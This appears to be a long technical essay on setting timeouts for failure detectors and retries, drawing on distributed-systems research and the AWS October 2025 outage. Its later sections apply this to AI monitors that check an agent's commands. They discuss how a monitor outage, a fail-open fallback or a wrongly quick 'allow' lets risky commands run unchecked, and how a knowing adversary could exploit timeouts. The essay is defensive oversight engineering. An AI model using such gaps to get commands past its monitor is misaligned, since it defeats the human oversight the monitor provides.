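A single timeout forces every part of a system to accept the same balance between speed and accuracy. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number that grows for as long as the silence lasts. Their detector keeps a sliding window of recent gaps between heartbeats, fits a distribution to them and calculates

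ϕ = −log₁₀ P_later(t),

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P_later(t) is the chance that a live process stays silent for longer than that. Each extra point of ϕ makes the silence ten times less likely for a live process. If t is instead the time since the system submitted a command, the log-normal example gives a ϕ of 2.5 at 30 seconds, 3.5 at 60 and 4.7 at 120.

Different parts of the system can then act at different levels of ϕ. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low ϕ it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, at a moderate one it gives that worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high one it removes the worker. An operator could start a spare monitor when ϕ reaches 2, at 20 seconds in the example, and retire the silent one only when ϕ reaches 4, at 82 seconds.

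Hayashibara and colleagues describe a ϕ threshold of 1 as carrying about a 10% chance of a mistake, a threshold of 2 about 1%, and so on. This is the chance of wrongly suspecting a live process on one occasion. The chance that a particular suspicion is wrong is different, because it also depends on how often processes crash. In the example, ϕ is 2.5 after 30 seconds, yet 97% of the suspicions at that point are false.

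The detector also assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has far fewer extreme values than a log-normal one. With the example's mean and variance, a normal distribution would put ϕ at about 9.5 after 30 seconds, implying that one live verdict in three billion takes that long, when the true share is one in 300. The documentation for two software products, Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* and Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, describes such detectors, and Akka's also uses the normal distribution. An operator who applies one to verdicts should choose the threshold by counting its mistakes rather than by reading ϕ as a probability.

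Hayashibara and colleagues' own test supports the same conclusion. For a week in April 2004, a computer in Switzerland sent a heartbeat to one in Japan about every tenth of a second, nearly 6 million in all. Neither machine failed, so every suspicion was a mistake. The mistake rate fell sharply as the threshold for ϕ rose from 0.5 to 2, and again between 8 and 12, where single lost heartbeats stopped causing suspicions. Taken literally, a ϕ of 8 is a one-in-100-million event, but that connection routinely lost single heartbeats.

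They also replayed the recorded arrivals through Chen and colleagues' detector. The ϕ detector did slightly better at settings that favoured fast detection and slightly worse at cautious ones. Since the two detect crashes about equally well, the reason to choose ϕ is its flexibility.

### Asking other machines to check

Sometimes the monitor is healthy and only the connection to it is bad. No timeout can reveal this, but querying the monitor by another route can. *SWIM*, by Das, Gupta and Motivala, uses this idea in a protocol for large groups of processes that watch one another.

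In each round, every member picks another and sends it a short message, called a ping. If no reply comes within a set time, the sender asks k other members to ping the same target and pass on any answer. If none of these attempts succeeds by the end of the round, the sender marks the target as suspected and spreads the news through the group by attaching it to later pings and replies. A target that learns of the suspicion can announce that it is alive. The group declares the target failed only if no such announcement arrives within a further timeout.

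A direct ping needs two messages to get through, and an indirect one needs four. If the network loses 10% of messages independently, a direct ping to a live member fails 19% of the time. By the formula that Das and colleagues use, adding one helper lowers the failure rate to 6.5%, and adding three lowers it to 0.8%, if all the helpers are working.

Das and colleagues had 17 processes join a group one after another while the software discarded 10% of all packets, with one helper per failed ping. The full protocol settled at a group of 12 members. Without the suspicion step, the group settled at 4. The basic version, which also lacked that step and announced changes in separate broadcasts, settled at 2. The suspicion step clearly helped, but the full protocol still left out 5 of the 17 processes. Das and colleagues caution that the result holds only for these settings and that other settings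 would make all three versions more robust.

Helpers are most useful when the fault lies in one network path. If the monitor itself is overloaded, it will answer every helper late, so the attempts will tend to fail together. Pings, like heartbeats, also fail to detect a monitor that still responds but has stopped producing verdicts.

### When the detector is the slow part

The waiting machine can also cause the delay. If an agent's computer is busy compiling code, it might not read the monitor's verdict until after the timeout, and the monitor would then look dead even though it had answered promptly.

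Engineers at HashiCorp, whose software Consul uses SWIM, traced some customers' false alarms to this cause. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, reproduced the problem on 100 virtual machines by giving some of them far more computation than they could handle. One overloaded machine was enough to cause some false failure reports about healthy ones. With four, healthy machines reported other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times. SWIM's suspicion step didn't prevent this, because an overloaded machine can be too slow to process the message that would clear the suspect.

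Their remedy, Lifeguard, makes each detector check its own health before it suspects another process. It keeps a score from 0 to 8, which rises by one when a ping fails, when the machine has to refute a suspicion about itself, or when a helper doesn't respond. Helpers now reply even when they can't reach the target, so if neither they nor the target seem to answer, the fault is probably local. Each successful ping lowers the score by one. The detector multiplies its basic ping timeout of half a second by the score plus one, so a machine in trouble waits up to 4.5 seconds.

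Lifeguard also starts each suspicion with a long timeout and shortens it when other members independently report the same suspicion. In a group of 128 members, with the most cautious settings Dadgar and colleagues tested, a suspicion lasts about 63 seconds if nobody else reports it. One further report cuts this to 37 seconds, two cut it to 21 and three to 10.5. A machine that is slow to process messages doesn't see these reports, so it keeps the long timeout. Finally, any member that pings a suspect tells it about the suspicion at once, which gives the suspect more time to respond.

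Dadgar and colleagues compared the two protocols by repeatedly pausing the messages of chosen members in a group of 128:

| | SWIM | Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False failure reports about healthy members | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| Those made by members that were healthy themselves | 1,326 | 25 |
| Median time to first detection of a real pause | 12.44 s | 12.45 s |
| Time within which 99.9% of first detections came | 19.40 s | 21.20 s |

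False reports fell by more than 98%. The typical detection time barely changed in a companion experiment with a single round of pauses. On its own, the adjustable suspicion timeout cut false reports to 3% of SWIM's total.

Less cautious settings improved both speed and accuracy. One combination reduced the median detection time by 17% and still eliminated about 97% of false reports. The most aggressive one cut detection time by almost half. Dadgar and colleagues emphasise that it also removed about 69% of the false reports made by healthy members, but the total fell by less than 2%.

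These tests all ran on one large virtual machine with artificial pauses, so the exact ratios may not apply to other systems. The idea should still apply, even to a system with a single monitor. If replies from unrelated services are also late, that is a reason to lengthen the timeout before suspecting the monitor.

### How long can the command wait?

A timeout often has to account for both how long a healthy monitor may take to respond and how long the command can safely wait. The operator can learn the first from records of response times, but the second depends on the command. Deleting an old directory can usually wait until tomorrow, whereas a command to stop a faulty release may have only 20 seconds before the release reaches customers.

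In the invented example, a live monitor takes longer than 20 seconds to return about 11 verdicts a day, and a monitor that has been silent for that long has less than a 1% chance of being dead. The system may still have to use its fallback then because the command has run out of time, but restarting the monitor as well would be a mistake.

In the directory case, by contrast, the monitor is probably dead after 120 seconds and needs replacing, but the deletion can stay on hold until the replacement has checked it. A system can handle both cases by keeping one timer for the monitor and another for the command.

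When a command can wait, a longer timeout adds little delay on average if crashes are rare. Raising the timeout from 30 to 120 seconds adds 90 seconds to the wait after each crash. With one crash every ten days, that averages 9 seconds a day, and the system avoids more than three false suspicions daily. The total delay is greater if many agents share the monitor, because all of them wait the extra 90 seconds.

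Sometimes no setting can meet the application's requirements. Chen and colleagues' procedure uses the longest detection time the application allows and the behaviour of messages on the network. Sotoma and Madeira (2003) explain in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* that if no heartbeat can arrive within that time, no failure detector can meet the requirements.

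### Delays that come in clusters

Chen and colleagues' formula multiplies the chances of separate heartbeats going missing, which is valid only if the losses are independent. They were not independent on the connection between Switzerland and Japan, where the network lost 23,191 heartbeats (0.4%) in 814 bursts, the longest lasting about two minutes. If the losses had been independent, nearly every lost heartbeat would have been on its own. In Chen and colleagues' worked case, a mistake requires three heartbeats to go missing together. This is very unlikely if losses are independent, but a single two-minute burst would cause it.

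Sotoma and Madeira extended the formula so that the chance of losing a heartbeat depends on how many the network has just lost in a row. In their simulations, it did better than the original when losses came in bursts and about as well when they didn't. Verdicts can cluster in the same way when a monitor is overloaded. An average of 3.4 false suspicions a day might mean three or four on most days, or 24 in a single hour each week.

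These formulas all assume that future delays will resemble past ones. Where delays change over time, as on a company network that is busy during working hours and idle at night, Chen and colleagues suggest recalculating the settings from recent heartbeats. The formulas also assume that the delay does not depend on what the monitor is checking, and recalculating does not help if that assumption is false. If the monitor takes longest over the commands that are hardest to judge, the 3.4 verdicts a day that miss the timeout are not a random sample, and they may include a large share of the commands it would have blocked.

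## What have large production systems learned from their timeouts?

In large production systems, much of the delay comes from the system's own reaction to earlier timeouts. The system resends requests, replaces servers and reassigns work, which adds load to components that were already late. The formulas for choosing a timeout instead treat delay as coming from outside the system. A well-documented recent case of timeouts adding to delay is the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025.

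### The AWS outage of October 2025

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a disruption in the company's Northern Virginia region started with a slow process that other software treated as finished. The disruption lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list of addresses, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then started to delete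 plans that were many generations old. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and DynamoDB's main address no longer led to any machine. The automation could not repair this, and engineers finished restoring the DNS records at 2:25 a.m.

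No timer expired here, but the clean-up relied on a similar guess. Deleting an old plan is safe only if no Enactor is still applying it, and the only evidence of that was the plan's age. A check at the moment of writing, as in a technique called fencing, would have caught the old plan. A monitor's "allow" can go stale in the same way if the files change after the verdict but before the command runs.

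The database failure then spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a permission that expires unless renewed. Renewal requires a check every few minutes, and the check relied on DynamoDB, so leases ran out one after another during the night. Virtual machines already running carried on normally, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease, so customers who asked for new machines got "insufficient capacity" errors.

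When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management software tried to re-establish leases across all its servers. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before finishing, and the software queued more attempts to replace them. The system stopped making progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse", and the engineers had no established procedure for recovering. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m. Restarting a slow process usually throws away useful work, but much of the work in these queues would probably have expired anyway.

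The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines, and by 6:21 a.m. that system was running late. This affected AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers. A separate subsystem checks the health of the load balancer's machines, or nodes, and removes any that fail. This subsystem was bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. The next check would often succeed, so nodes kept dropping out of DNS and coming back.

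In failure-detector terms, these were false suspicions that the detector soon withdrew. Chandra and Toueg's consensus protocol can tolerate any number of those, but here every suspicion removed working capacity, and the constant switching added load to the checking subsystem. Checks then ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, because this safety feature was doing more harm than good. The healthy nodes returned to service and the connection errors stopped. Engineers switched automatic failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

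AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover. The checks can still be wrong, but many wrong results at once will do less damage. AWS also promised to limit incoming work to the EC2 systems that distribute network settings, based on the length of the queue. It disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it had fixed them. Some customers had trouble for up to 15 hours, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*.

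### How retries keep an overload going

Bronson and colleagues named this kind of collapse "metastable failure" in 2021. A temporary problem pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own behavior keeps it there after the problem is gone. Brooker (2021) quotes their remark that the root cause is often "features that improve the efficiency or reliability of the system". Retries are the most common example.

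Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and a client that normally sent 5. The client gave up on a request after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. For ten minutes, it sent 15 requests a second instead, and the queue filled. When the queue held 150 requests, a new one waited about 15 seconds, so the client gave up before the answer came. After the surge, the client's 5 requests a second could still turn into 30 attempts a second, three times what the server could handle, so the queue stayed full. The system did not recover in the following half-hour. It did recover when the queue was limited to 35 requests. The server then turned excess requests away early, and the longest wait was about 3.5 seconds, so answers arrived before the timeout.

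A server in this state works at full capacity but achieves very little. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model, in which much of the server's work goes to retries of requests it has already answered. Engineers usually respond by cutting the load. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the failure also disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. A server can avoid the failure without that extra delay by handling first attempts before retries. The paper also describes an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, somewhat as the load-balancer nodes did at AWS.

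*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, 21 from public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. The longest case, at IBM, lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests.

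Systems that serve language models are vulnerable too. Zhang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* with vLLM, a program that serves models to many users. They sent it requests at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. The client gave up on any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds and retried up to three times. If every request uses all four attempts, a load of 60% becomes 240%.

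An obvious remedy is to tell the server to stop work on any request that the client has abandoned. It helped somewhat but did not restore service in any run. Abandoned requests left the queue, but retries took their places at the back. A retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its own 120 seconds ran out, so the server began reading the prompt and then had to stop. In detailed traces of one model, requests that the server later aborted took up 79–85% of all the prompt text it processed. Zhang and Wang tested two other remedies on the same three models:

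| Retries | What else the operator did | Requests sent after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Normal service returned within the 12 minutes |
| On | Nothing | None got an answer |
| On | Cancelled abandoned requests | 13–38% got an answer |
| On | Limited retries to 10% of first attempts | Normal service returned, but many requests from the surge itself never got an answer |
| On | Attached each retry to the work already under way | All got an answer, some of them late |

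The last remedy conflicts with cancellation, because a retry can't attach to work the server has already stopped. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this on the model where Zhang and Wang tried it.

Zhang and Wang used artificial traffic on a single graphics processor, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. But their setup resembles an AI monitor shared by many agents, where repeated requests for verdicts can stop every agent from getting one. Limiting retries would get the monitor working again, but some commands would get no verdict and the fallback would decide them. Attaching retries to work already in progress suits oversight better because every risky command needs an answer. Zhang and Wang recommend this approach when every request must be answered.

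### Amazon's advice on retries

AWS calls retries "selfish" because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chances. The extra load multiplies when several layers of software retry independently. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, a failing database at the bottom receives 243 (3⁵) times its normal load. AWS therefore prefers to retry at only one layer.

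AWS also recommends exponential backoff, in which the client multiplies its waiting time after every failure, up to a maximum. Clients that fail together would still wait equally long and retry together, so AWS adds jitter, a random change to each wait. Suppose 1,000 agents lose their monitor at the same moment and time out 30 seconds later. If they all retry immediately, the monitor gets 1,000 requests in the first second after it recovers, compared with about 33 a second if each agent adds a random wait of up to 30 seconds.

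Jitter spreads retries out but doesn't reduce their number. To reduce it, AWS gives each client a quota. The client can retry freely until it has used up its quota, and after that only at a fixed slow rate. AWS's programming tools have included such a limit since 2016, and according to AWS's *Retry behavior*, their default mode now combines a quota with backoff and jitter. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* adds that clients should cap the number of retries or the total time spent on them, citing metastable failures as the reason.

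A popular alternative is the circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can add considerably to recovery time. Using one with a monitor adds another problem, because every risky command goes to the fallback while the breaker is blocking requests for verdicts.

### Timers with the wrong value, or no timer

Programmers sometimes get the timeout itself wrong. *Understanding Real-World Timeout Problems in Cloud Server Systems* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2018) examined 156 timeout bugs in 11 widely used server systems. In 65 of them (42%), the timeout value was wrong or misused. Another 31% came from a missing timeout, and 12% from handling a timeout badly, such as by retrying too many times. About 40% of the bugs made all or part of a system unavailable, and 2% destroyed data.

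Some of the wrong timeout values were too high and others too low. In HBase, a database, one timeout was set to the largest value the variable could hold, so a client could hang for about 24 days after a server failed. The developers cut it to 20 minutes. Another HBase timeout was one minute, but a server sometimes paused for longer than that to free memory. Every session then expired, and the system failed. In HDFS, a system for storing files across many machines, a program waited one minute for a machine to finish moving data. If the move took longer, the program kept sending the same request. The resulting error messages referred to a limit on threads, not to the timeout.

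Misleading messages like that accounted for 12% of the bugs, and 60% produced no message, so an operator who sees commands fail may not know that a timer is responsible. Logging every expired timer, along with when the late answer arrived, would reveal both kinds of wrong value and provide the data for setting a better one.

One of the HBase bugs came from using the same timeout for several operations. The timeout was too long for reading data and too short for deleting it. A monitor that checks both one-line commands and long scripts could easily have the same fault.

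AWS sets timeouts from measured response times and lists some pitfalls of this method. It fails for clients that connect over the internet, because the server's measurements leave out most of the network delay. It also fails when nearly all responses take about the same time. The timeout then sits just above the typical response time, and a slight slowdown makes a large share of requests time out at once, so AWS adds some padding. In one Amazon system, a timeout of about 20 milliseconds worked well except just after the company deployed new software. Engineers found that the timer included setting up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds but happened only once per server. They first lengthened the timeout and later had each server open its connections before it received any traffic.

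A timeout that suits one system can be useless in another. *DDB* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for distributed programs, lists the default timeouts of three such systems, and the shortest are between 50 and 250 milliseconds. With any of those timeouts, a monitor that usually takes 2 seconds to respond would appear dead.

### Components that slow down without stopping

Hardware can also become very slow and keep running. Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues (2018), in *Fail-Slow at Scale*, collected 114 reports of this from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories, covering every major type of component. In one case, a gigabit network card slowed to a kilobit per second. Jobs waiting for the slow machine kept their places on healthy machines, which slowed the whole cluster of 100 machines.

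Engineers needed weeks to find 18% of such faults and months to find 23%. They found 1% within minutes, and the time is unknown for 37%. One reason for the delays is that the cause may be far from the symptom. In one report, a fan broke, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. Another reason is that hardware retries failed operations without reporting the errors. This works well while errors are rare, but when they become frequent, the retries slow the device.

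A system that relies on heartbeats would miss some of these faults. One network lost 40% of large packets and no small ones. A heartbeat is a small message, while a request for a verdict may contain a long conversation, so a monitor behind such a network would seem healthy but fail to receive many of its requests. Li and Huang call this mismatch "differential observability".

Comparing a component with its neighbours can also miss a fault that slows them all equally. Gunawi and colleagues describe a data-processing system that starts a second copy of any task that lags behind the others. When a network card on one machine slowed down, every task that needed data from that machine slowed down equally. None lagged behind the rest, so the system started no copies. In an experiment, this reduced a cluster of 30 machines from 170 jobs an hour to one job an hour within four hours. They suggest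 measuring each transfer separately. For a monitor, that would mean recording how long the command took to arrive, how long the model took to judge it and how long the verdict took to return.

Slow hardware can also cause the kind of flipping seen at AWS. In one report, a storage system automatically removed disks marked "bad" and restored them when they were marked "good", and the constant changes disrupted customers' virtual machines. A common protection is to require several good results in a row before restoring anything.

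During the AWS outage, a partial failure defeated a fail-open fallback. AWS's Support Center looks up customers' account details in another system, and AWS had designed it to skip that step if the lookup failed. The lookup returned invalid answers instead of failing, and the Support Center acted on them, locking out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A monitor that wrongly replied "allow" would likewise fail to trigger its fallback.

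*Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies software bugs that appear only when hardware slows down.

### Which incidents become public

None of these counts measures how often timeouts go wrong. AWS publishes a full account only after events with a broad and significant effect on customers, and its list has 18 entries since 2011. A minute-long restart of one healthy server after a false suspicion will not appear there, nor will the many timeouts that worked as intended. Huang (2022) searched more than 600 public incident reports to find the 21 metastable failures. Those reports were selected from unusually bad days, so 21 in 600 isn't the share of all failures that are metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare in general but surprisingly common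 among widely reported outages.

The other samples have similar gaps. Gunawi and colleagues relied on engineers' memories of incidents that were severe enough to remember, and they counted each cause once per institution, however often it recurred. Dai and colleagues searched bug reports for the word "timeout". Most of the bugs they found produced no error message, so there are probably others that nobody has traced to a timeout.

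Almost none of these systems faced an opponent. In the cases that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues collected, about 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs and about 35% were surges in load, and they list no deliberate attacks. The incidents are good evidence that a short disturbance can cause hours of delay without anyone intending it, but we can't use them to estimate how often someone who knew the timeouts and retry rules could cause such a delay on purpose.

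### When every server fails its check at once

Amazon's advice on failing servers needs particular care if the servers are monitors. Cui's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6* summarises an article on health checks by AWS engineer David Yanacek. He recommends that automation stop sending traffic to a single bad server, but keep sending it to all of them if the whole fleet appears to be failing. Separate faults rarely hit every server at once, so the problem is more likely to be in the check or in something the servers share. Removing every server would also guarantee an outage.

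AWS has built this rule into its products. According to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*, a load balancer whose servers all fail their checks "fails open" and sends requests to all of them. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, also favors treating a server as healthy. It has many checkers test the same server and, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*, considers the server healthy if more than 18% of them report that it is, so 4 good reports out of 20 are enough.

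Amazon has some reservations about the rule. In Cui's summary, its engineers are sceptical of behaviour they can't fully test, and failing open doesn't distinguish a real failure of the whole fleet from a false alarm. In systems without this rule built in, Amazon sets thresholds beyond which the automation must stop and call a person.

On a website, a load balancer does little harm by continuing to send traffic to servers that have all failed their health checks, because if the servers really are broken, visitors would have gotten errors anyway. If an operator runs five copies of a monitor and all five fail their health checks, "failing open" could mean two things. The system could keep sending commands to the five copies and hold each command until a verdict comes back. This follows the load balancer's rule and is reasonable if the copies are merely slow. Or the system could conclude that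 the health checks are probably wrong and let the commands run without a verdict. This second meaning is the one that matters for oversight, and the load balancer's reasoning doesn't support it, because a false alarm about the monitors is no evidence that the commands are safe.

Even the first option assumes that a broken monitor will be slow or silent and won't give wrong verdicts. Cui also describes a known weakness of load balancers. Many send each new request to the server with the fewest requests in progress. A server that fails instantly always has the fewest, so it attracts more and more of the traffic. Amazon's solution is to delay error responses until they take as long as successful ones, which works because the server can tell that it is returning an error. If a fault made a monitor answer "allow" at once, it would attract most of the commands in the same way, but this solution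 wouldn't help because its replies would look like ordinary verdicts.

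## Why is an AI monitor harder to time, and what signs of life can it give?

A database does similar work for most requests, so an unusually slow reply suggests that something is wrong. An AI monitor's work varies far more. It may have to read one line or a day-long conversation, and it may answer with one word or write several pages of reasoning first. A healthy monitor can therefore take 2 seconds to check one command and more than a minute to check the next.

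### Where the time goes

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a request to a language model into three stages. The request first waits for the server to schedule it. The model then reads the whole input, a stage called prefill, and produces the first token of its answer (a token is a word or part of one). In the last stage, decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. This gives

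response time = waiting time + reading time + (output tokens × time per token).

*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) gives formulas for how long a model takes to read its input and write its output. Reading x tokens takes ax² + bx + c seconds, where a, b and c depend on the model and the hardware. The squared term comes from attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another, so doubling a very long input more than doubles the reading time. The time per output token rises with the length of the input and the number of requests the server is handling at once.

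In this invented example, one monitor judges two commands, the first near the start of a task and the second after hours of work.

| | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.2 s | 3 s |
| Reading | 5,000 tokens in 0.5 s | 150,000 tokens in 24 s |
| Writing | 65 tokens at 0.02 s each, 1.3 s | 1,500 tokens at 0.03 s each, 45 s |
| Total | 2 s | 72 s |

The monitor is working normally in both cases. The second input is 30 times as long as the first but takes almost 50 times as long to read. When the 30-second timeout expires, the monitor has read the whole conversation and written 100 of its 1,500 output tokens.

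The system can measure the input before sending it and allow for the reading time. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Code waits one second longer for the first sign of a response from Claude for every 32 KB it sends. The system cannot measure the monitor's output in advance, but it can set a maximum length. At 0.03 seconds per token, a maximum of 2,000 tokens limits the writing to one minute. The wait for a busy server has no such limit.

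### Why healthy monitors are sometimes slow

Reasoning takes time because the model has to write it out. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several safety classifiers, which judge whether a request or a reply is harmful. Llama Guard 3 answered in about 3 tokens and took 29 milliseconds. GuardReasoner, a model of the same size that explains its reasons first, wrote 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds. It was also more accurate on harmful requests, with an F1 score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms) of 81 out of 100, against 69 for Llama Guard 3. Liu and colleagues then built a classifier that reasons in internal states instead of text. It scored 83 and took 57 milliseconds, so part of the delay is avoidable. *Protect* (2025) sends the verdict first, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text, and the explanation afterwards, when it can no longer improve the verdict.

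Some monitors reason only about suspicious commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that answers with a single token and passes whatever it flags to a second stage, which reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. Response times from such a monitor should form two clusters, which a single log-normal curve would fit badly.

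The slow cluster also contains every command that the monitor eventually blocks. Suppose an operator picks a timeout that 0.1% of all verdicts miss, and all the late verdicts come from the second stage. In 10,000 actions, 10 of the roughly 850 flagged commands would get late verdicts. That is about 1.2% of flagged commands, twelve times the rate the operator chose.

Sharing a server adds waiting time, which grows steeply as the server fills up. In the simplest queueing model, the average response takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as on an idle server, where u is the share of capacity in use. At 50% use it takes twice as long, and at 90% ten times. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) also uses queueing models to describe how load multiplies the response times of AI services.

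The effect can be much milder when every request is small. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that reads at most 4,096 tokens and answers with one. When the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the 99th-percentile response time rose only from 77 to 104 milliseconds. Long inputs, however, can occupy the processors for a long time and interfere with other requests, according to *VPP* (2026), so one agent's long conversation can delay the verdict on another agent's one-line command.

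Rate limits cause a different kind of delay. A provider may refuse a request because the customer has sent too many, and the client then waits before trying again. If the provider refuses four attempts and the client waits 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds after them, a verdict that takes 2 seconds arrives after 17 seconds. An operator who records only the total time would blame the monitor for a delay that came mostly from the retry rule. Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times, with similarly growing waits.

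### Measured response times

In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same question every hour for five days in July 2025 to models hosted by five companies, limiting answers to 512 tokens. In only about 120 calls, one model, Llama-3.1-405B, took anywhere from 6.5 seconds to 7.5 minutes. The researchers suggest that requests may have queued for scarce processors, or that the cloud machines varied in speed.

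Other models were much steadier. The standard deviation of the response time was 4% of the average for Gemini-1.5-Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. In a later test, paying OpenAI for priority cut GPT-4o's average from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and its variation from 26% to 16%. Newer models have surpassed all of these, so the times are out of date, but the differences show why an operator should measure the service that runs the monitor.

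Small classifiers answer faster, but their slowest responses can also take much longer than the median. One classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median response time of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took more than 326 milliseconds, about eight times as long. The ratio is about ten in the log-normal example with a 2-second median.

A monitor's delay also depends heavily on how it reaches its verdict. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares monitors for robots by the average time each added to a task. A purely rule-based monitor added almost no time, and monitors that made one call to a small model per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. One that had several models debate added 9.7 seconds, and one that reasoned about every movement added 22.8 seconds.

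A design target is a poor guide to how long a monitor will take to respond. AgentGuard's *Latency and deployment modes* gives a target of 15 milliseconds for 95% of messages, but the measured latency on an ordinary processor was 2 to 3 seconds.

### How often do model providers fail?

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the public outage records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. For APIs, the median time to resolve an incident was 1.23 hours at OpenAI and 0.77 hours at Anthropic, and the median time between incidents was about two days at both. More than 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours, but 6–8% lasted over a day. Incidents were most common during working hours, when companies' agents are probably busiest too.

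Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives more recent figures from the providers' status pages. In the 90 days to early September 2026, the same kind of service was available 99.94% of the time at OpenAI and 99.5% at Anthropic, or about 1.3 and 10.8 hours of downtime. These are averages over many models and customers, so a particular monitor may have done better or worse.

Users seem to be noticing more problems. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises a count of days with exceptionally many complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and two cloud services. The count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Complaints also rise when more people use a service, so failures did not necessarily become eight times as frequent.

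A service can also become unreliable without going down. According to *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status notices, requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 timed out unusually often for about 12 hours starting on 31 March 2026. A monitor running on either model would have answered some requests and not others.

### When the monitor fails and the agent does not

If an outage stops the agent and the monitor together, the agent proposes no new commands, so nothing dangerous gets through unchecked. The work may stop halfway, but it can resume later. If only the monitor stops, the agent keeps proposing commands with no monitor to check them, and the fallback determines what happens to them.

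An agent and its monitor can fail at different times even when they use the same provider, because they often run on different models. On 28 April 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reported a 17-minute problem with that model. On 3 September, Claude Sonnet 5 had errors for 19 minutes. Half an hour after it recovered, a longer incident began. Anthropic's list of affected models included Opus 5 and several others, but not Sonnet 5. If an agent had been running on Opus 5 and its monitor on Sonnet 5, the monitor would have been affected first and the agent afterwards.

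The pattern can also change within one incident. Pulsetic, which republishes Anthropic's notices, shows that on 30 July 2026 every model except Opus 5 had recovered by 6:26 UTC. About an hour later, Opus 5 had recovered but errors on Sonnet 5 were rising again, and half an hour after that the errors had moved to Fable 5. The incident lasted about five hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

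A partial outage is risky even if it affects both models equally. Suppose each model independently fails on one request in five. The agent then completes 80% of its attempted steps, and a fifth of those get no verdict, so 16% of attempted steps produce an unchecked command.

A monitor hosted with a different provider from the agent's is more likely to fail while the agent keeps running. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time and their outages are independent, the agent runs without a working monitor for about 10.7 hours in 90 days. It is better to use the second provider for a spare monitor, because both monitors would then be down together for about 3 minutes in 90 days.

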